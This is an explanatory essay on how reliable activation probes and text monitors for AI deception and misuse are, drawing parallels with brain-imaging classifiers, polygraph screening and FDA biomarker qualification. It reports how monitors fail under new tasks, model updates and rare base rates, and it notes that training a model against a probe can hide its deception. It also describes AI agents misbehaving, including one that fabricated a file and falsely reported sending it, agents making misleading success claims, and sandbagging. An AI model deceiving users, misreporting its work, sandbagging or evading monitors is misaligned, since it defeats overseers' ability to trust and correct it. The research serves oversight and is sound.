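Some monitors don't need this kind of evidence. Google's probes for cyberattack requests could be useful even if they respond partly to the vocabulary of hacking. They would raise false alarms about security students, but the operator can count these mistakes. If the error rates stay stable on the prompts users send, the operator can rely on those rates without knowing why the probes work. Langleben and Moriarty made the same case for lie detection by comparing it to antidepressants, which doctors prescribe without fully understanding how they work.

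*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose, but recommends comparisons with random networks even for purely practical tools. An operator can also learn a lot by changing the input, without looking inside the model. Sadhu and colleagues found the flaw in compliance detectors by swapping rules. A similar test for deception would keep a statement the same while changing whether the model believes it.

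Anyone who acts on the signal itself needs a causal explanation of it. If a developer trains a model until its deception probe stops raising alarms, the model may become more honest, provided that the activations the probe reads contribute to the deception and no other pathway can replace them. If those activations only accompany the deception, the training may remove the warning and leave the deception in place. An auditor who treats the absence of an alarm as proof of honesty takes a similar risk, because the model may deceive without producing the signal.

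## Does accuracy hold for new people, new tasks and updated models?

Researchers seldom test a finished classifier on patients from a different source, because recruiting a second group is expensive. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) avoided that expense by using data from five completed drug trials, obtained through a data-sharing project at Yale.

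All five trials tested antipsychotic drugs on people with schizophrenia, and together they had four-week results for 1,513 patients. For each trial, the researchers trained a model to predict which patients would meet a standard definition of remission. The model was a weighted sum, like a scan classifier, but its 217 inputs came mostly from medical histories, symptom ratings and laboratory tests, with no brain scans. They then tested it in four ways:

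| Tested on | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same patients that trained the model | 72% |
| Other patients in the same trial | 60% |
| Patients in a different trial | 54% |
| Patients in one trial, after training on the other four | 54% |

Accuracy on other patients in the same trial was 60%, where guessing would score 50%. The 60% comes from cross-validation, which trains a model on all but one part of the data, tests it on that part, and repeats until every part has been tested. Many published studies report only this kind of test. When the researchers tested models on patients from a different trial, only 3 of the 20 pairings beat chance, even though the trials used the same diagnostic criteria and symptom scale.

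Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may not have recorded the most useful information, or that outcomes may depend on details of how each trial was run. Other models have done better. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, researchers trained models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and on 323 with a first episode of psychosis, then tested the models from each group on the other. Balanced accuracy for remission was 63.5% to 65.7%, modest but clearly better than guessing.

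Models may fail to generalise partly because they have too many inputs, and a brain scan supplies tens of thousands. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* reports that a model with 33 informative inputs generalised after training on only 384 patients. Models with many uninformative inputs added failed to generalise even after training on 1,414. The extra inputs often improve the score on the training data, so a researcher who looks only at that score has a reason to keep adding them.

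### Small samples and lucky findings

*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens et al., 2022) measured how strongly brain scans relate to mental ability and psychiatric symptoms. It used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total, while the median imaging study has about 25. In the most carefully cleaned data, from 3,928 children aged nine or ten, the median size of the correlations, whether positive or negative, was 0.01. The largest correlation that replicated in separate data was 0.16, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variation between people.

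Smaller studies had often reported correlations above 0.2. Some simple arithmetic shows how that can happen without anyone making a mistake. A correlation in a sample of n people counts as statistically significant only if it is larger than

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is about 2. With 25 people this comes to 0.40. If the true correlation is 0.16, any study of 25 people that finds a significant correlation in the right direction exaggerates it at least 2.5 times. The studies that find nothing significant are less likely to be published. With 2,000 people the minimum falls to 0.04, and a study can report the true value.

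Stricter statistics make the exaggeration in small studies worse. Correcting for the number of tests removed the active voxels in the dead salmon, but it also raises the threshold for significance, so in a small study only the findings most exaggerated by chance pass. Marek and colleagues found that about 5% of significant correlations were significant again in a new sample of the same size when samples had fewer than 500 people, and a quarter were when samples had almost 2,000.

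Models that combine many brain measures predicted better than single measures, but their accuracy was also inflated in the data used to train them. The average correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.46 in that data and 0.17 in new people.

### How many people are enough?

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that nobody should treat a score on the training data as an estimate of accuracy. When they used cross-validation instead, the exaggeration disappeared. In one of the three datasets, they found that 75 to 500 people were enough for replicable results on five of six traits.

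Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues replied to Spisak and colleagues (2023) by running the same code on a larger dataset, testing 64 combinations of a brain measure and a trait. With 1,000 people in the training set, 31% of the combinations replicated, compared with 14% with 500 people and none with 75. Even the strongest result, for general mental ability, was about 40% less accurate than in the dataset Spisak and colleagues used.

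That dataset came from young adults who each spent an hour in the same scanner. The larger one came from children at 21 sites, each scanned for 20 minutes, on scanners from three manufacturers. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the loss was due to the scanners. The two research groups agree on more than their exchange suggests, including that larger samples are better and that very small effects need thousands of people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that a study's design matters as well as its size.

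Spisak and colleagues also described a case where a small sample was enough. An fMRI pattern for physical pain, which Wager had helped develop from as few as 20 people, worked in more than 600 others across 20 studies. The states it distinguished differed by 2.3 standard deviations, almost nine times the largest single difference in the depression study. Like a scan before surgery, the pattern compares different states of one person. A probe's task is similarly easy because it usually compares different states of one model.

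### When the test data are not really new

Cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy only if the test data play no part in building the classifier. Researchers call any such influence, even indirect, leakage. Suppose a study records brain waves from 40 people, cuts each recording into 100 short pieces and divides the pieces at random between training and testing. Almost every person then has pieces in both sets. The classifier can learn to recognise individuals and recall their diagnoses, which produces a very high score but is useless for anyone new. *Electroencephalography in Subjective Cognitive Decline and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, a review of EEG tests for early memory problems, lists possible leakage of this kind as a concern. It rated all ten prediction models it assessed as being at high risk of bias.

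Testing many classifiers on the same people and reporting only the best score is a less obvious form of leakage. A laboratory might test 100 classifiers on 50 people, half of them patients, when none of the classifiers is better than chance. The scores would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The best of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the laboratory could publish an accuracy of roughly 68%. With 1,000 people, the best score would be only about 54%.

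This seems to have happened in a public challenge to detect autism from brain scans, which Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues cite. The longer researchers worked with the data, the better their cross-validated scores became. But the models with the best cross-validated scores did worse on scans the organisers had held back.

Differences between scanners can also mislead a classifier. Suppose 80 of the 100 people scanned at one hospital are patients, compared with 20 of the 100 at another. A classifier that recognises only which scanner produced an image will be right 80% of the time. Cross-validation won't reveal that this classifier would be useless at a third hospital, because images from both scanners appear in every training and test set.

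Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for such weaknesses in 555 models, published over three decades, that diagnose psychiatric disorders from brain scans. In *Evaluation of Risk of Bias in Neuroimaging-Based Artificial Intelligence Models*, they rated 83.1% of the models as having a high risk of bias and found that 71.7% had too few participants. No study had properly checked calibration, for example whether about 80% of the people given an 80% chance of illness had it. They judged none of the models ready for clinical use.

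A high risk of bias means only that an accuracy figure may be wrong. But a related review, *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry* (Chen, Hu and Liu, 2023), found that small samples, poor cross-validation methods and a lack of independent testing were each associated with higher reported accuracy. It also found that accuracy was lower in studies that tested their models on people from other countries.

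### Scanning the same person twice

A test can't be more consistent than the measurement it relies on. Researchers check consistency by scanning people twice and calculating an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = variation between people / (variation between people + variation between scans of the same person)

Test-retest reliability is 1 when each person gets the same reading both times. A 2020 meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues found an average of 0.397 for brain activity during tasks across 90 studies, according to *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging*. Values below 0.4 are conventionally considered poor. *The YOUth cohort study* cites an older analysis of 13 studies that found a higher average of 0.50. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* reports that Elliott and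 colleagues also tested whether factors such as task type, task length and the time between scans affected reliability, and found that none made a significant difference.

Inconsistent readings hide real relationships. The correlation that a study can expect to observe is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the scan × reliability of the other measure)

If a scan has a reliability of 0.397 and a symptom questionnaire has a reliability of 0.94, like the questionnaire Marek and colleagues used, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is about 0.61. A true correlation of 0.30 would then be measured as only 0.18.

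Noise is only part of the explanation. The thickness of the brain's outer layer has a reliability above 0.96, yet Marek and colleagues found that it predicted mental ability and symptoms less well than brain activity did. Even a perfect scanner would probably not have produced a test for depression. fMRI can still be useful before surgery despite a low ICC, which may only mean that a task such as finger-tapping activates nearly the same area in everyone.

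With an AI model, this source of error almost disappears. The same prompt produces the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences.

### New kinds of deception

Probes face the problem that Chekroud and colleagues found when they tested their models on other trials. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and tested them on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers. The training examples were simple facts, each shown once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probes learned to identify which instruction preceded the fact.

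The researchers then varied the recipe in 2,000 ways. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the differences in performance, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%. They therefore wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and compared the resulting probes:

| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten collections |
|---|---|
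| Standard instructions from earlier research | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each collection, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

On one collection, in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the standard probe scored 0.374. That is worse than guessing, because the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, a model was told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

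The 0.797 figure has the same weakness as the accuracy reported by the laboratory that publishes its best classifier, because the researchers used the test results to pick each winning probe. They checked how much this mattered by picking a winner on half of a collection and testing it on the other half. The same probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the probes seem to have real specialities. But when the researchers generated new examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the best three in only 8 of 16 cases.

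Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations train probes for the kinds of deception that worry them most. This makes sense for a company with a specific concern, such as a model that hides its abilities, but it is less useful to an auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding.

The information that a probe needs is usually present in the model's activations. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on examples from the same collection, nine of the ten had an AUROC of at least 0.993. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated why a probe misses this information when it is trained on other examples. They trained a probe on role-played deception in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested it on three other collections. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two collections about insider trading,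 and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

They next broke the activations down into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 100. By testing components on labelled examples from each new collection, they found sets of 8 to 15 that worked much better. The probe still learned its weights from role-play alone, but it could use only those components. The components that the original probe had relied on most did not transfer.

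An auditor wouldn't have labelled examples of the new deception, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that doesn't need them. They showed a language model the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, and asked it to describe the difference and judge whether it would carry over to other situations. They kept the 19 components with the top rating:

| Collection | All activations | Chosen by the language model | Chosen with labelled examples |
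|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (harder collection) | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

This closed 78% of the gap for insider trading and 25% for sandbagging. The easier insider-trading collection left little room for improvement. The study covers one small model and one set of training examples, so the percentages may not hold for other models or examples. The results suggest that probes pick up superficial features of their training examples even when a better signal is available, much as a scan classifier might pick up differences between scanners.

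### New settings

Another way to stop a probe from relying on superficial features is to train it on many kinds of example. Hollinsworth and colleagues drew their training examples from 28 sources, including quizzes, games and conversations in which someone had pressed a model to lie. They also tested how the amount of data affected probes' ability to catch sabotage by agents, using between 3,000 and 152,980 training examples. On the three largest models, performance in the SHADE-Arena tests rose across that range without levelling off.

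No brain-imaging study has been able to recruit patients on that scale. Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, and researchers can only recruit people who already have schizophrenia. But the 152,980 examples are less independent than 152,980 people would be, because most of the examples reuse existing material. Similarly, researchers who scanned 25 people a thousand times each would learn a lot about those 25 people but not much about everyone else.

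The experiment also can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety, because each smaller training set contained an equal share from all 28 sources and so included every kind of example. Hollinsworth and colleagues could test variety by leaving out whole sources and measuring how much the probes' performance drops. Variety may matter more than quantity, since Natarajan and colleagues found that changing the facts made little difference to their probes' performance, while changing the kind of deception made a lot.

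More data also allows more complex probes. On Kimi K3, the two probes that combined information across layers and tokens had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for a set of linear probes. With the sample sizes of a typical brain study, the more complex probes would probably have memorised their training data.

### New versions of the same model

A company may change a model many times after someone has built a monitor for it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested what happens if the monitor stays the same. Duan trained linear probes on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and ran the original probes on the updated models' activations.

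Some of the updates were quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The others were fine-tuning, which means training the model further, here with a cheap method called LoRA that adds a small set of new weights. A "large drop" in the results below is a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC, and a probe is "unusable" if its AUROC ends up below 0.70:

| Update | Tests | Large drop | Unusable |
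|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 1,440 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantised model | 240 | 54% | 14% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, and it apparently leaves most activations close to where they were. After fine-tuning, the loss of accuracy varied widely between monitors, with large drops in 57% of tests for personal information but only 8% for unsafe prompts. It is hard to predict which monitors will lose accuracy. Training a model to handle personal information differently made the monitor for personal information less accurate, but training it to refuse unsafe requests barely affected the monitor for unsafe prompts.

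The AUROC can also understate how much accuracy a monitor loses after a model update. For the monitor of high-stakes situations, the AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014 across all updates, but the share of cases caught at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Fine-tuning seems to move the information without destroying it. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A hypothetical model with only two activations illustrates why the old probe fails. Before the update, the first activation is about 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and the probe reads only that one. If fine-tuning moves the difference to the second activation, the probe no longer detects it, although the model still distinguishes the prompts as well as before.

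This suggests a repair that doesn't require labeled prompts. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model, fitted a formula that converts the new activations back into the old ones, and applied the old probe to the converted activations. In another 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them.

Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC. This was a lenient standard, and most probes exceeded it. The typical AUROC for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The method failed, as it should, when Duan deliberately mismatched the prompts.

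None of the four monitors detected deception, and both models are far smaller than the ones companies now sell. The updates were also modest. A new generation of a model may have a different number of layers or activations, and realignment might not work between two models that have learned to process text differently. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they trained a separate probe for each of their eight models with hidden goals, even though all eight were fine-tuned from the same original.

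A new scanner is the closest equivalent in brain imaging to a model update, since it can change every reading in a hospital at once. Illness, age and medication also change patients' brains, but not all on the same day. To measure the new scanner's effect, the hospital would have to bring back people it had scanned before. An AI company knows when it has updated a model and can run the same test prompts on both versions.

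Such a rerun is enough for a monitor of harmful requests, because people can label the prompts once and reuse them after every update. For deception, the labels may become wrong, because a statement that was a lie for the old version might be an honest mistake for the new one if the update has changed what the model believes. Realignment could also leave a new problem undetected. If fine-tuning has accidentally given the model a goal that it conceals, a formula fitted to ordinary prompts may not work on the activations that occur during concealment.

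## What is an alarm worth when the thing sought is rare?

Even a monitor that stays accurate on new tasks and updated models can raise mostly false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true, depends on the base rate as well as on the test. If the base rate is p, the true cases that the test flags make up a share p × sensitivity of everything tested. The non-cases that it flags make up a share (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives

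positive predictive value = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose a lie-detection test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 84%. If half of the people who take it are lying, 83% of those who fail are liars. If one person in a thousand is lying, only 0.5% of those who fail are liars. Judging an alarm therefore requires knowing how common lying is among the people tested, as well as an error rate such as Laken's "6%" in the Semrau case.

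### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A calculation much like this one appears in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The US Department of Energy was giving polygraph tests to employees of its laboratories in order to find spies, and a committee of scientists reviewed whether the research supported this. The committee supposed that 10 of 10,000 employees were spies and that the polygraph had an accuracy index, equivalent to an AUROC, of 0.90. It thought the real figure would be lower. It then compared two thresholds:

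| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The strict threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but simply calling everyone loyal would be right for 99.9%.

The polygraph can be useful in a criminal investigation, where the people tested are already suspects, yet nearly worthless for screening employees. The committee considered a weaker test, with an AUROC of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 50%. If half the suspects are guilty, 81% of those who fail are lying. If the same test screens a workforce in which one person in a thousand is a spy, 0.4% of those who fail are lying.

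The National Research Council also worried about people who passed, because officials in several agencies seemed to regard them as cleared. At the strict threshold, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or 0.08%, compared with 0.10% of the whole workforce, so passing is very weak evidence of loyalty. The committee thought that Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI for 15 years, could have taken three such tests in that time and would probably not have been caught before doing considerable damage.

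It concluded that the Department of Energy had to choose between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many spies. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) reports that the department stopped using the polygraph for general screening of applicants and employees in October 2006.

### A million transcripts

AI companies face the same arithmetic on a larger scale. Suppose a company runs a deception monitor on a million transcripts, of which 100 contain deception, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 95%:

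| | 1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.9% | 49% |

Even with one false positive in 10,000, about half the alarms are false. The second column is also optimistic, because a company that raises the threshold to avoid false alarms will usually miss more true cases.

Nobody knows how often AI models deceive people in real use, and the rate seems to vary widely. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched about 8,600 real transcripts for agents that made misleading claims of success. It found severe cases in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat, but in only 0.1% of transcripts from Transluce. If a monitor had 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, about 64% of its alarms would be true in the first group and 9% in the second. OpenAI's *Predicting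 LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* plots rates of misbehaviour on a scale from 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns. The example of 100 in a million is in the middle of that range, although a turn is only part of a transcript.

Estimates of the base rate can include false alarms. If a study's judges flagged 1.8% of all sessions, but wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, more than half of the flagged sessions would be false alarms.

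### A second check

Suppose the company applies a second monitor, with the same sensitivity and the same 1% false-positive rate, to the 10,094 transcripts that the first one flagged. If the two monitors' errors are independent, about 90 of the 95 true alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones remain. The positive predictive value rises from 0.9% to 47%, but the company misses about five more real cases.

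The benefit can nearly disappear if the monitors' errors are not independent, for example because both flag any mention of passwords. If the second monitor also flags 30% of the first one's false alarms, 3,000 remain and the positive predictive value is 3%. Running the same probe again on the same transcript adds nothing, because it produces the same score.

Doctors often use a second test in this way. A mammogram produces many false positives, and a biopsy then shows which of the women have cancer. The polygraph had no comparable follow-up test, so the National Research Council said that agencies, if they used the polygraph at all, should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. But investigations can take a long time. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers concerned were in effect suspended, some for years.

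Operators of AI monitors can often tell quickly whether an alarm is correct by reading the request or the agent's logs, but they can't do this when the alarm is about a hidden goal.

### High AUROCs and missed cases

Gao measured how many cases monitors catch once an operator has fixed a limit on false alarms. The limits were 5% and 10%, and Gao chose each threshold on separate data so that, with 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate would stay below the limit. Three of the monitors had these results:

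| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| Whether an agent will obey planted instructions | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% |

The first two monitors combined activations with information from the text. Gao had decided beforehand that a useful monitor should detect at least 80% of cases at both limits, but none of the three did.

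The first result is better than it looks because the threshold was stricter than necessary. Gao had only 69 negative cases for setting it, and had to use the highest score among them to be confident of meeting the 5% limit. In the test, the monitor flagged only 0.7% of negative cases. A monitor that used only the text detected 37.8% of positive cases under the same limit, so the activations helped considerably.

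The third monitor's 0% comes from only 38 cases, so its true detection rate could be as high as about 8%. Two other monitors for the same task raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20% of cases, at thresholds meant to keep the rate below 10%. Gao calculated that a rate of 18.7% or more would occur only about twice in a thousand tries if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold. The threshold was unreliable because the two sets of cases differed.

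Gao also retrained the refusal monitor's activation probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected 81% of cases instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A developer who chose between the two versions by AUROC, or a regulator who set a minimum AUROC, would have favoured the original, which was worse at the 10% limit. The experiment was exploratory, though, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

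### Many chances to raise a false alarm

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a monitor that checks every step has many chances to make a mistake. If each honest step has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%

If a monitor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a twenty-step task is 64%. Real errors may cluster in the same tasks, which lowers the share of tasks with a false alarm. In the extreme case, where either all of a task's steps raise a false alarm or none do, that share is still 5%. To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks with independent errors, the operator would need a rate of about 0.5% per step.

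*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on agents working in simulated versions of everyday apps. Many of the tasks put pressure on the agent, for example through a corrupted file or an order that conflicted with the user's request. One agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote its own file under the original name and reported that it had sent the label. An AI judge compared the agents' reports with records of what they had seen and done.

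The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 runs, 37 of which contained such claims. Its results depended heavily on the threshold:

| False alarms allowed per honest turn | Deceptive runs detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 1% | 18.9% |

The false-alarm rates are per turn, whereas the detection rates are per run, and runs in the benchmark averaged about 16 turns. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 28% of honest 16-turn runs, and a rate of 1% would do so in 15%. An operator who wants to avoid interrupting honest runs would therefore find this probe less useful than they would expect from the table.

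On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than those of the agents that had made the false claims. A probe on the original agent might do better. There were also only 37 positive runs, so the difference between 56.8% and 18.9% is just 14 runs.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI report a better result in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). They trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from agents' transcripts and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of whole harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a text-based monitor using Kimi K3.

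The harmless sessions in the validation set were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from SWE-chat, the same threshold produced false alarms in 0.56%, and a stricter one in 0.09%. A false-positive rate measured on hard cases can therefore greatly overstate the rate in ordinary use. The text-based monitors raised fewer false alarms than the probe on the SWE-chat sessions, and they did better at low false-alarm rates on short, isolated requests. The probe detects misuse by people rather than deception by a model.

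### How many honest cases does a low rate require?

An operator who wants to promise a low false-alarm rate needs enough honest cases to set the threshold. Suppose the operator runs the monitor on m honest cases and places the threshold at the highest score among them. The true false-alarm rate will exceed 5% only if all m cases happen to fall outside the highest-scoring 5% of honest cases. For independent cases, the probability of this is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident of avoiding it, the operator needs

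0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The minimum is therefore 59 cases. The same calculation for lower rates gives:

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Minimum number of honest cases |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Gao had only 23 independent negative cases for a fourth monitor, but even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false-alarm rate of zero, viewed alone, might be mistaken for good performance.

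Even a few thousand test cases leave a lot of uncertainty about how many false alarms a monitor would raise at the scale on which companies operate. One of the text-based monitors in Alfano and colleagues' study flagged none of the 3,217 ordinary sessions at either threshold. The researchers calculate that its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or 1,200 per million sessions.

The cases must be independent, so 100 turns from one conversation don't count as 100 cases. The cases must also resemble those the monitor will be used on.

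The transcripts used to set a monitor's threshold must be honest, which is hard to guarantee. If one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, a random sample of 30,000 will contain about three deceptive ones. A good monitor will score those three very high, and an operator who assumes they are honest will set the threshold above them. The monitor would then miss similar deception in future. To prevent this, someone has to examine the highest-scoring transcripts before setting the threshold.

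None of these minimums guarantees that the monitor will catch anything. To measure sensitivity, the operator needs confirmed cases of deception, and few exist.

### Learning from a handful of examples

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents so far in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and the number for any one model is smaller. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, asked whether developers could train useful probes from so few examples.

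Probes were trained to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using one to ten positive examples. Some probes received equally few negative examples, while others received 1,750 for spam or 340 for dishonesty. Among the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average for both tasks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they raised the detection rate by about 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made almost no difference to the AUROC.

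For spam, they also used a language model to write more positive examples. A moderate number helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they began to detect the language model's style.

This is encouraging for developers, who have plenty of ordinary transcripts and very few confirmed lies. But it is premature to call the probes "reliable". Spam is an easy subject for a modern language model, and an improvement of 3 percentage points in detecting dishonesty is small. The researchers could measure these gains because they had many more positive examples to test on, which a developer with only three confirmed lies wouldn't have.

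Suppose the developer trains a probe on other material and it catches all three lies. A probe with a sensitivity of only 37% would catch all three about 5% of the time, so the developer can't rule out that it misses most lies. Catching all 44 incidents in METR's catalogue would be much stronger evidence, since it would put the sensitivity above about 93% if future incidents resembled those 44. But any incidents used to train the probe can't also be used to test it.

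### Sorting cases and judging models

Companies can use a monitor for triage, to choose which cases people should examine first. In the example of a million transcripts, the monitor with a 1% false positive rate flags 10,094. At five minutes each, reading them all takes about 840 hours, or about nine hours for each deceptive transcript found. That may be a reasonable use of time, because it finds 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts, while reading the same number at random would be expected to find about one.

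OpenAI uses a text-based monitor on its internal coding agents. The monitor grades interactions by severity and sends suspicious ones to people for review, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. It covered tens of millions of runs in about five months, according to AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. At that scale, a false-positive rate of 1% would send hundreds of thousands of harmless runs to the reviewers.

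False alarms do more harm if the monitor blocks requests automatically, because they interrupt people who have done nothing wrong. When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for Gemini's cyberattack probes, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. Even so, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short, harmless coding prompts, or 7,000 in every million.

An auditor who wants to know whether a model is ever deceptive has a harder problem. Suppose the auditor runs the monitor, with its 1% false positive rate, on a million transcripts from each of two models, one honest and the other deceptive in 100 transcripts. The monitor raises about 10,000 alarms on the honest model and about 10,094 on the deceptive one. Chance typically shifts each total by about 100, so the auditor can't tell from the totals which model is deceptive.

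With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the honest model produces about 100 alarms and the deceptive one about 195, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the comparison works only if the auditor knows that both models have the same false-positive rate. An honest model with a rate of 0.02% would produce about 200 alarms and look as bad as the deceptive one. The auditor would have to read the flagged transcripts and base any verdict on their contents.

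The auditor could instead question the model directly about a hidden goal, using a probe like the one from Hollinsworth and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 94% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The relevant base rate is then the share of models that have the goal. Nobody knows whether that share is closer to one in ten, in which case 78% of alarms would be true, or one in a hundred, in which case 24% would be.

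Since the auditor doesn't know which goal to ask about, a thorough audit might cover 50 possible goals. If the errors are independent, an honest model then has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold would lower that chance but raise the risk of missing a real goal. The auditor could instead keep the threshold and test whether the model acts on any of the goals that raised an alarm.

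## What should a regulator require before relying on a monitor?

A drug company that wants to use a new biomarker in its trials can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review the evidence for it. AI monitors have no established equivalent, so a regulator that wanted to rely on one would first have to decide what evidence to require. Medicine has long experience of making such decisions, including some bad ones.

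### How the FDA qualifies a biomarker

When the FDA accepts the evidence for a biomarker, it "qualifies" the biomarker for a stated context of use. Any company can then use the biomarker in that context without proving its value again. Qualification covers only drug development, as the agency explains in *Qualifying a Biomarker through the Biomarker Qualification Program*. Clearing a test for use on patients takes a separate decision. A company can still persuade the FDA to accept an unqualified biomarker for a single drug.

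A context of use can be precise. In December 2025, the FDA qualified a measure of bone density for testing osteoporosis drugs. Companies can now use the percentage change in density across the whole hip after 24 months, measured with a particular type of X-ray, instead of counting fractures. This applies only to phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come last before approval. The participants must be women past menopause who have osteoporosis and a risk of fracture, so a trial in men would need its own evidence.

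The evidence came from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, according to UCSF, the university where one of the project's researchers works. Qualification took 12 years from the start of the project, according to *Proxy Praxis*, published by the Washington think tank IFP.

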